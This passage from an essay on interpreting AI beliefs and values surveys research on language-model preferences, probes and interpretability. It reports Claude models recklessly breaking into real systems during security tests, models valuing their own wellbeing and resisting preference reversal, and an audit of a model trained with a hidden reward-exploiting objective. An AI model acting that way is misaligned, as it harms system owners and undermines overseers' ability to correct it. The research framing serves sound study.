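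The theorem covers only what overseers can learn from behaviour, and they usually know more than that. The greenhouse staff may have the simulator, the training rewards and earlier versions of the agent. If training rewarded plans that paid off only after many steps, the staff have some reason to think the agent plans ahead. If training accidentally rewarded separating colours, the agent is more likely to be doing it out of liking or leftover habit than because of a complicated theory of plant disease. The staff could learn more by finding out how the agent computes its choices.

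But the staff still need an assumption about how training shapes what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a similar idea about people, treating human biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced. They object that this wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Smith and colleagues make a similar point about the suggestion that language models want to reduce their training error. An animal's behaviour may help spread its genes without the animal thinking about them.

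### Changing a belief and watching what happens

The staff could also give the agent a textbook showing that colour is unrelated to disease. The theorem still applies, because a planner that ignores rewards can produce any response to the textbook. But the staff can learn a lot from this experiment if they assume that the agent pursues its aims sensibly and acts on the same beliefs throughout the greenhouse.

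If the agent keeps moving pots after reading the textbook, the staff still need to know whether it believed the book. In the earlier example, it moved a pot whenever 10*p* + *w* was greater than 2, with *p* for the chance it gave an outbreak and *w* for the value it put on separation. To distinguish the effects of *p* and *w*, the staff could bolt some touching pots to the floor and offer the agent a spray that prevents outbreaks but reduces yield by 1 unit. An agent that cares about the crop should spray whenever 10*p* is greater than 1. If it used to spray the bolted pots and stops after reading the textbook, 10*p* is now at most 1. If it still moves the loose pots, *w* must be greater than 1, so it values separated colours for their own sake.

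Language models make it harder to assume that the same belief guides both choices. A model that reads the textbook may take it as an instruction to act as if colour didn't matter, and behave differently when it no longer has the book. Researchers can also try to implant a belief by training a model on documents that present it as true. Smith and colleagues report that this sometimes fails, especially when the belief is implausible, so researchers have to check whether the model has acquired it. Smith and colleagues think it may be more promising to study beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says, as the spray test does.

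## Whether present language models have stable preferences

Language models usually answer when asked what they prefer, but researchers disagree about whether those answers reflect stable preferences. Some have found that a model's choices between outcomes fit a single ranking closely enough to predict choices it hasn't yet made. Others have changed a model's answers by reversing the order of the options or letting it say "no preference". Most of these experiments record only what a model says, so they can't show whether it would act on the preferences it states.

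### Ranking 500 outcomes

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of things that could happen, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the earth. They gave 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

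The researchers then looked for utilities that would account for the answers. Because a model doesn't always choose the same option, they gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

*P* = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. For example, if a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time.

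A flexible enough utility function can fit any record of choices, so Mazeika and colleagues tested theirs on pairs of outcomes they hadn't used to fit it. The predictions were more accurate for more capable models, and circular preferences were rarer. If a model's preferences were random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did.

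Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos or placed the questions after long passages of code.

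These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but the main result has held up. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, using outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94 per cent of the held-out choices on average, and at least 89 per cent for every model and type of outcome.

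### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The least human results came when Mazeika and colleagues asked models about different numbers of lives in different groups and calculated how many lives in one group a model would exchange for a life in another. GPT-4o appeared to value one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and one atheist's life about as much as ten Christians'. It also appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

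Larger models were also less willing to accept a future in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles defending a preference against change, which can be a sign that the preference is a value, but Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the models actively resist retraining. In the same study, GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, much as people do.

The exchange rates depend on a curve that the researchers fitted for each group,

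*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of lives, *a* measures how much the number matters to the model, and *b* is its utility for a single life. If *a* is the same for two countries and their values of *b* differ by *d*, one life in the favoured country is worth *e*^(*d*/*a*) lives in the other. When *a* is 1, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of about 2.3. When *a* is 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough. A shocking rate can therefore come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a weak one in a model that takes little notice of numbers.

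Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the format of the questions had created the preference. They had GPT-4o compare lives between every pair of the 11 countries in the original exchange-rate analysis. On a four-point scale with no middle option, it favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When the scale had five points, with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time.

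Khan and colleagues conclude that a model largely constructs its answers in response to how researchers ask, but their result doesn't quite establish this. A person with a slight leaning might also choose a neutral answer if one were available, and GPT-4o's neutrality could be a reflex from training. But if GPT-4o valued one Japanese life as much as ten American ones, its answer that Japanese and American lives are equal would have to mask a strong preference. A sharper test would have it choose between saving ten Americans and saving one Japanese person, with "no preference" as a third option. A model that values everyone equally should save the ten.

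### Averages and single answers

Khan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and four other models on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the answer in words instead of by number. These format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries (a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, across the 15 countries in the data).

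The models then judged pairs of job application letters that had the same content but expressed opposite cultural attitudes, such as individualism and collectivism. When a model had to give reasons before its rating, the results changed significantly for three of the six attitudes tested, but preferences about hierarchy hardly changed.

These findings are compatible with a stable ranking, because the two teams measured different things. Suppose a model chooses the kayak 95 per cent of the time when it is option A, and 55 per cent when it is option B. Mazeika and colleagues would average the two figures to get a 75 per cent preference, and that average could be the same in every experiment. Khan and colleagues would report the difference of 40 percentage points.

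Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging by arguing that a model may express indifference by always picking the same letter. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". Counting these cases as ties made the utilities fit the rest of the choices better, which is good evidence of a real tendency beneath the effects of format. But an overseer usually needs to predict a model's response to one prompt, and an average over many prompts can predict that poorly.

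Some other evidence of instability concerns how well models portray people rather than what the models prefer. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) had five models answer survey questions as a 52-year-old married man from Berlin, Dhaka or New York. As the man from Berlin, GPT-4o rated the importance of God in his life 6 on a scale where 10 meant very important. When the researchers reversed the scale, it answered 8, equivalent to 3 on the original scale. Its answers as the man from Dhaka matched the Bangladeshi survey on eight of ten questions in the original order but only four in reverse. Llama 3.3's answers as the man from New York matched the American survey on two questions in either order, and on five when the model could answer in its own words. With only ten questions, small differences mean little, but these are fairly large.

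In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when models estimated what a person would pay for things. Someone who would pay 30 dollars for one item and 20 for another should pay 10 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates were not consistent in this way, and no single utility function could faithfully summarise them.

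Khan and colleagues also tried to make models answer like people from particular countries. Even when a program had optimised the prompts, the models' answers differed from real people's about twice as much as answers from different countries differed from one another. But a model that imitates people badly may still have firm preferences of its own. In a further test, they grouped countries by a few of six cultural attitudes, and the groups hardly matched those based on all six. The same was true of the human survey data, so this is not evidence that models in particular lack values.

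### Do preferred outcomes make a model work harder?

Zhou and Ackerman tested whether the rankings affect anything besides answers to questions about preference. They had their seven models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese for an imaginary competition. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the entry won. For one entry, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and for the other, from the bottom third. A panel of three language models then compared the entries without seeing which outcomes the sponsor would fund.

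The entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The researchers also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice.

| Change to the prompt | How often the changed version won |
|---|---|
| Promising a preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
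| Urging the model to make an effort | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Promising to fund something harmful, compared with no promise | 40.5% |

The models could therefore have improved, and the last result shows that they did not ignore the promises. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model elsewhere. This is a serious objection to treating the fitted utilities as values, since a value should guide choices across many situations.

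The models may still have preferences. Training may have taught them to work equally hard whatever the outcome, as a conscientious translator does for every client. Most of the outcomes were also lives saved, so even a less preferred one gave the model some reason to do well. Zhou and Ackerman mention that earlier in 2026, Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted which donations the models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed tasks. The rankings seem to carry over more readily to decisions that resemble the original questions, such as which cause to support, than to effort.

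### Systematic and random errors

A model's mistakes can also indicate whether it has a stable aim. If its mistakes all tend towards the same result, it may be pursuing something other than its task, but if they are scattered, this is less likely. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this by dividing a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its behaviour changes when it repeats the task. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error. Suppose the greenhouse agent should leave the pots alone, and the staff record 1 if it separates them and 0 if it doesn't. If it separates them in 90 per cent of runs, its error is 0.9, with 0.81 from bias (0.9 squared) and 0.09 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.1. If it separates them in 10 per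 cent of runs, its error is 0.1, with 0.09 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.9.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that was random. Longer attempts at the same question were more erratic than shorter ones but about equally accurate, so difficulty does not fully explain the pattern. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat more random on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every attempt at a question about being disconnected.

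Hägele and colleagues expect future AIs to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results count against the idea that ability automatically brings a single fixed aim. But the measure can miss an aim that seldom affects behaviour. An agent that separates the pots in one run out of ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9 even if it has the same motive each time. A steady aim can also produce varied behaviour if there are several ways to achieve it.

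### Working back from behaviour to an objective

Other researchers have tried to recover a model's objective by inverse reinforcement learning. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. They then looked for a reward function that scored the trained models' harmless outputs above toxic outputs from before the training. The recovered functions correctly classified 84 per cent of test sentences for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Training with these functions reduced toxicity about as much as training with the original reward.

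The ambiguity that the theory predicts also appeared. For the smaller model, the search produced 60 reward functions, one per round. Eight classified sentences about equally well but scored them differently. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as useful because it gives developers several plausible objectives to choose from. But the researchers already knew what the training had rewarded and chose their examples accordingly. If training had also taught the models to favour short words, the procedure might never have revealed it.

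Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, started from a theory of human politeness. In their experiment, a speaker has to comment on something like a friend's cake, which the speaker privately rates from one to five stars, and a language model chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases. The theory gives each phrase a total utility of

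*U* = ω₁*U*(informing) + ω₂*U*(pleasing) + ω₃*U*(appearing).

The first term measures how well the phrase conveys the speaker's real opinion, and the second measures how good it makes the listener feel. The third measures how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The number φ describes that balance, from 0 for pure kindness to 1 for pure information. The researchers worked out the weights and φ from the phrases the models chose.

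In an earlier study, φ was 0.49 for people who were trying to be informative and 0.37 for people who were trying to be kind. When Murthy and colleagues gave models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the same goals, φ shifted in the same direction but much further. When the models were given neither goal, φ was about 0.2 higher in versions that reasoned before answering. The researchers also trained two open models with two sets of feedback and two training methods. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model had a more lasting effect than the feedback or the method.

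This approach gives precise answers by assuming that the models choose phrases roughly as people do and balance the same three goals. These are normative assumptions of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable, and they prevent the method from finding a fourth goal that no human speaker has. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe language models better. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) draws on wider evidence, from strategic games and fifteen economic choice tests, but it too has to make assumptions about the models' mistakes. It assumes that a model tends to choose better options more often and occasionally answers at random.

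### Break-ins during security tests

In 2026, Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, which makes them, examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given them internet access.

A false belief that the systems were simulated could explain this conduct. Breaking into a simulated system harms nobody and is what the test requires, so a model that cared about other people's systems might do it without hesitation. Recklessness could also explain it, since the models had evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted this evidence and pursued their tasks recklessly, and it classed the behaviour as misaligned. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

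As in the greenhouse, we can't tell from the action alone whether a model's beliefs or its values led to it. A model might go ahead because it is almost sure that its target is simulated, even though it cares a great deal about harm to real systems, or because it thinks the target is probably real but doesn't much mind harming it.

Anthropic's judgement concerns how the models handled their evidence. As Lewis recommended, an interpreter can ask what a reasonable subject would have believed after seeing the same things. If there were strong signs that the system was real, poor reasoning could explain a model's firm belief that it was simulated, and so could not caring enough to check. Neither explanation requires alien values, because anyone can understand the aim of finishing an assigned task. The lack of concealment fits a sincere mistake, but it also fits a model that saw nothing to hide.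 Repeating the tests in a sealed copy of the network, with progressively clearer signs that the targets were real, would show how much evidence it takes to make a model stop.

### The model or the character it plays

Most studies that fit a utility function treat inconsistent answers as noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this assumption. Suppose a model chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time. If it has one ranking with random noise, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b, broke this rule in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The paper argues that the inconsistencies have a structure that noise can't explain.

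A model's preferences can be unstable even when a ranking predicts its choices with high accuracy, because the ranking can predict which option the model chooses more often even if it chooses the other almost as often. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) therefore distinguishes two standards for a ranking of seven moral principles. The weaker standard requires the model to agree with the ranking at least half the time on every pair of principles, and the stricter one raises this to at least 90 per cent.

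If a model has several rankings, it may be because it can play several characters. Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer their questions as various American politicians. Its ranking as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its ranking as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its ranking as Donald Trump. The ranking a model gives when nobody assigns it a role may likewise belong to the helpful assistant that its developers trained it to play. That ranking would still matter, since most users deal with the assistant, but the same preferences might not guide the model in other roles.

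Developers can change which preferences a model expresses. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73 to 91 per cent. Making such changes carry over to very different situations is harder. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, which almost eliminated the models' own misconduct in a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not in separate audits.

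Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), also from Anthropic, is less encouraging about alignment training in general. It reports that such training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are consistent if broad transfer is possible but depends heavily on what the training contains.

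Present models have preferences in a limited sense. In a given role and format, many rank outcomes consistently enough for someone to predict their next choice. There is much less evidence that the same priorities guide a model when its role changes, or when it does something other than choose between options. An overseer who wants to rely on a preference has to test it in the role and setting where the model will work.

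## What looking inside a system can add

Overseers can't watch a model in every role and setting before deploying it, but they can examine the network that will act in all of them. Suppose two greenhouse agents behave alike in every test the staff can run. One estimates the risk of disease, and its estimate rises when pots of the same colour touch. The other doesn't estimate disease at all. An interpretationist who looks only at behaviour would have no basis for telling them apart. But anyone who could trace how the two networks reach their decisions would have good reason to say that only the first has a false belief about disease.

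Looking inside can also improve predictions, which is what interpretationists care about. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had language models write short passages about visits to two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". Each model then processed the same text again. During the passages about one zone, they altered the model's activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) by adding a pattern that distinguishes pleasant passages from unpleasant ones. They then removed the pattern and asked the model which zone it would continue in. In five of the seven models, a more positive pattern reliably made the zone more attractive. Someone who read only the text could not have predicted this, because the text was identical in every condition.

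### From behaviour to computation

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) connects this kind of evidence with radical interpretation. Davidson's interpreter started from behaviour and Lewis's from all the physical facts. Chalmers proposes a computational version for AI that starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and the relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers can know nearly all the computational facts.

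Chalmers aims for thought logging, the automatic listing of an AI's most important beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they arise. His sample log for a chess program records the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that a queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A log for the greenhouse agent might record the goal of a large crop and the judgement that red pots spread disease when they touch each other, or it might record only the goal of keeping red pots apart. Chalmers doesn't yet know of a broad and reliable way to produce such logs. He adds that some entries might need new notation because no human sentence expresses them.

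Writing the log requires a rule for what an internal state represents. One rule, the information principle, is that a state represents whatever it correlates with under the right conditions, which may be those of training. Researchers apply it when they look for the inputs that activate part of a network. Another, the use principle, is that what a state represents depends on the processing and behaviour it leads to. Researchers apply this rule when they change that part of the network and watch what the system does.

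Suppose one unit in the greenhouse agent is active whenever matching colours touch, and switching it on makes the agent spray against disease. The information principle suggests that the unit represents touching colours, and the use principle suggests that it represents disease. A false belief that colour spreads disease could produce this combination. Chalmers thinks a full theory will probably need both principles, because the information principle works less well for abstract ideas like democracy, and the use principle often allows several interpretations.

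### Believed, wanted or only considered

Finding a concept in a network doesn't show what the network does with it. As Chalmers points out, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding a whole proposition isn't enough either, because the system might believe it, want it to be true, or suppose it to work out what would follow. For example, an agent planning to prevent a fire and an arsonist planning to start one both have to represent the fire.

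Most methods are better at finding beliefs than wants. A common one is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. Training it requires examples labelled with the right answer. Researchers can easily label the squares of a game board, but they would need independent evidence of what a system wants to label examples of its wants.

A model's choices can supply that evidence. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had two open models choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to work out a utility for each task, as Mazeika and colleagues had done for outcomes. They then trained a probe to predict these utilities from the models' activations. They wanted to know whether the probe had found an evaluative representation, which encodes how favourable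 something is to the model, or only a descriptive one. A person who represents an ice cream as good, and not merely as cold, has an evaluative representation of it.

For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the utilities at 0.87. The probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but it scored harmful tasks higher when the model was prompted to play an evil character. The scores did not reverse for a probe that used a separate model's encoding of the same conversations, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the change. When Gemma was choosing between two tasks, the researchers also added the probe's pattern to the activations for the first task and subtracted it from those for the second. By varying the strength and direction of this change, they could make Gemma choose the first task anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent of the time.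 A random pattern had no effect.

This is good evidence of a state that works like a want, but the state may do other things too. The same probe gave true statements higher scores than false ones. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained 50 models to pick one word over several others, and a measure of internal value rose for that word even in ordinary sentences. This measure is also linked to a model's confidence in how a task is going. A high reading for a tidy greenhouse could therefore mean that the agent wants tidiness, or only that it thinks it is doing its job properly.

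It may also be unclear whose preference the researchers have found. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant partly predicted the evil character's preferences (a correlation of 0.24), even though the two sets of preferences were slightly opposed. The characters seem to share some of the mechanism that produces preferences, though Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying them all. In Berg and Kaiser's experiment, the hidden pattern had about the same effect when the passages described another person's visit. The models seem to have stored the pattern as a fact about the zone, more like a belief that the place is pleasant than a memory of enjoying it.

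### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined behavioural tests with probes. They had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way to a goal square in mazes drawn as text. The model could see the whole maze and moved one square at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floor to dense walls. The model did worse in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

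In one version, the model had to fetch a key to open a door blocking its way, and it did so in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed over a useless key, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time.

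As with the greenhouse agent, several explanations fit. The model might want keys, might falsely believe it needed this one, or might be following an association without any aim. Arghal and colleagues suspect an association, since collecting keys usually leads to progress in games. Their probes couldn't settle the question because they tested for what the model represented about the maze and its own plans, not for anything like a want.

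The probes recovered a rough map. One probe, a small neural network, correctly identified the contents of about 70 per cent of squares from the model's activations. It usually marked the squares containing the agent and the goal, but it also marked their neighbours and did poorly on walls. Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66 per cent of the time once the model had finished reasoning, compared with 25 per cent by chance, but it rarely predicted five moves in a row.

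A decoded map of what the model seems to believe about the maze can show whether a bad move made sense given those beliefs. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from a poor picture of the maze and not from a lack of goal-directedness. They may be right, but in an open maze, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so even a randomly wrong map would make many mistakes look correct. Overall, the model's moves matched the best route on the real maze about 87 per cent of the time, compared with about 83 per cent for the decoded map. The researchers attribute this difference to reducing a blurred map to single squares.

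### Acting against apparent beliefs

An agent can also have the right information and fail to act on it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured this with the same model in a 9 × 9 maze. They define the belief-action gap as

gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the action taken,

where both expected values depend on the agent's own beliefs. Suppose the greenhouse agent is 70 per cent sure that a pot is red. Bay A is the right place for a red pot and bay B for a blue one, and the right place is worth 1 to the agent and the wrong place 0. Bay A then has an expected value of 0.7 and bay B of 0.3, so if the agent chooses B, the gap is 0.4. Knowing the colour for certain would raise the value of its best choice from 0.7 to 1. That remaining 0.3 measures what it loses through ignorance, not through acting against its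 beliefs.

Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs with probes and its values by inverse reinforcement learning. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between its moves and its apparent beliefs was 0.47 when it had to answer immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned, even though the probes were much worse at locating it in the maze after reasoning. Part of this improvement may come from the estimated values, which predicted only 29 per cent of moves in new situations before reasoning, barely better than chance, and 45 per cent afterwards.

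The researchers also tried to change the model's decisions. When they added a sentence to its reasoning asserting that its second choice was correct, its preferred move usually changed. This happened in 62.5 per cent of cases even when the model was at least 95 per cent sure. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move to its activations produced that move only 3.6 per cent of the time, the same as a random pattern. Yet the researchers could use a probe on the same activations to estimate quite accurately how decided the model was. Okcu and colleagues conclude that information can be readable in a network without controlling what the network does, although other ways of editing the activations might have worked.

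### Searching for a planted aim

Researchers can test their methods by giving a model a hidden objective and asking other people to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes such a test. The researchers taught a model about flaws in the systems that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model then also did other things it had been taught those systems would reward. Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three found the hidden objective, using searches of the training data and behavioural tests as well as methods for looking inside the network. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find it.

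This result supports giving overseers as much access as possible. It doesn't show how much of the teams' success came from looking inside the system, because the successful teams also had the training data. The planted aim was also one people can describe in a sentence.

### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current internal methods are too fragile to identify beliefs and desires. One probe for truth failed on statements containing a negation, so it must have found something narrower than truth. A probe might also find a property that usually accompanies truth, such as being widely believed by experts. In work on the board game Othello, researchers got very different results depending on whether they labelled the pieces by colour or by whose turn it was.

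Their main worry is that probes can't rule out rival explanations. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, without believing it. Belief and acceptance would both guide what she says in court, so a probe might respond to either. Beliefs should follow the evidence and stay the same across contexts, while acceptance can depend on what is at stake. To tell them apart, someone has to vary the evidence and the stakes and see what she does.

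Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to start with behaviour, varying a model's prompts, tools, earlier conversation and training. They recommend severe tests, which a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail. They compare starting with behaviour to research on electric fish, in which scientists found a mechanism for filtering signals only after watching the fish hunt and learning which signals came from prey. They doubt that internal methods will provide the largest part of the answer, but don't reject them.

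This objection is strong against using internal evidence alone, but weaker against combining it with behavioural evidence. Gilg and colleagues combined them by using choices to train their probe and then altering the activations to change the choices. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural methods misleading at best, since researchers who alter part of a network have to observe how the network then behaves.

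Even careful experiments inside a network can leave several explanations that fit the results equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found many different circuits in simple trained networks that each reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that in larger models, researchers may find one computation behind a behaviour and miss others that contribute to it.

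Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, add that the most important fact may not be visible inside the system. They imagine a speaker who uses shortcuts to produce sentences and occasionally corrects them against the rules of grammar. They hold that this speaker follows the rules, even though a scan during ordinary speech would show only shortcuts. Similarly, if something regularly corrected the greenhouse agent's habits based on their effect on yield, staff who found only habits in its network could wrongly conclude that it had no aim.

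### Values without a name

Probes depend on labels that people already have, so they could miss a value that nobody has a word for. Cappelen and Dever imagine an AI that searches for the cause of falling lifespans and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a spell of high air pressure. The common factor could be an unknown disease, or it could fit no human category. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 described what activated the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL, and tentatively linked one neuron to truth, skin or sun. That neuron may respond to several ordinary things or to one thing for which people have no concept, and Cappelen and Dever don't claim to know which.

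Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, makes a similar point by imagining memoirs of humans who serve ants. In one, humans take satisfaction in killing anteaters that threaten a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside colonies and kill them, usually in time to protect the ants. The ants could not have foreseen this, and nobody could explain an anteater farm to them afterwards. If ants had a probe for "defending the colony", it might respond at every kill without detecting the farms.

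In another memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics, and sends some ants on spaceships at close to the speed of light. The council has all the concepts it needs, but Conitzer doubts that its question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would no longer be the same kind of creature. He also considers that the relationship between advanced AI and people may not be like the one between people and ants. With enough help, people might be able to follow the AI's reasoning, though he sees no good grounds for confidence about this.

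Methods that need no labels partly address this problem. A sparse autoencoder expresses a network's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set, and researchers find out afterwards what each pattern responds to. Chalmers discusses one for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million patterns, of which about 100 were active at a time. One pattern responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthening it made Claude talk about the bridge obsessively. Slightly under half of the patterns seemed interpretable when Claude itself judged them. The rest could include a value that has no name, but they could also include many patterns that mean nothing. Even an interpretable pattern may not be a desire. Chalmers notes that a pattern for sycophancy might be active whenever the model flatters someone, whether or not it has the concept of flattery or the goal of flattering.

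People could also invent words for what they find. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) recommends this because machine concepts only partly overlap with human ones. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), researchers taught models new words from examples without changing the rest of the network, then asked the models what the words meant. Some of the answers made no sense to people but had the intended effect when used in prompts. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) describes one case in which a new word stood for single-sentence answers and the model gave "lack" as a synonym. Asking for "a lack answer" produced much shorter replies.

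In that case, the researchers chose the word's meaning themselves. With an alien value, they would have to start from an unexplained pattern. The greenhouse staff could call the pattern "zorp" and learn which layouts raise it and what the agent will give up to raise it further. They could then predict the agent fairly well without seeing any point in zorp. Cappelen and Dever would warn that a word defined only as "whatever activates this pattern" gives people little understanding of the concept behind it.

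### What the greenhouse staff could find out

Internal evidence would help the staff most in testing for a false belief. They could look inside the agent for an estimate of disease risk, check that it rises when like colours touch, and lower it directly. If the agent then stopped moving pots, it had probably been trying to prevent disease. Unlike the textbook test, this wouldn't depend on persuading the agent. Before any pot with a new glaze arrived, the staff could also trace the colour signal back to its sensor and discover that it was an infrared reading.

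To test for a leftover of training, the staff could make the agent expect that moving a pot would leave pots of the same colour touching. If it moved the pot anyway, it was probably not trying to separate the colours. Bad planning would be more likely if the agent wanted yield but didn't estimate the effort of sorting, or made an estimate that didn't affect its decisions. The case for an alien value would be strongest if none of these explanations fit, and the staff found an internal state that rose with the expected separation of colours and guided the agent's choices no matter how it had to separate them. A failed edit would prove little, because the staff might have changed the wrong part of the network.

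The staff would still need some assumptions that resemble charity. Suppose they find a number that is high when the agent expects separated colours, and the agent always takes the option with the highest number. The number could measure how much the agent wants each result, but the same network could also belong to the reversed agent from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which hates separated colours and always does what it hates most. To rule this out, the staff have to assume that agents generally pursue what they want, which Chalmers thinks is probably part of what wanting means.

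They also have to assume that a state represents the same thing from one day to the next, and that it represents something reasonably natural. A unit that has responded to every red pot so far might represent either "red" or "red, or standing in a bay nobody has tested". These assumptions correspond to Davidson's principle of coherence and Lewis's rule against contrived contents. They are much weaker than Davidson's full principle of charity, because they don't require the agent to want anything that the staff want.
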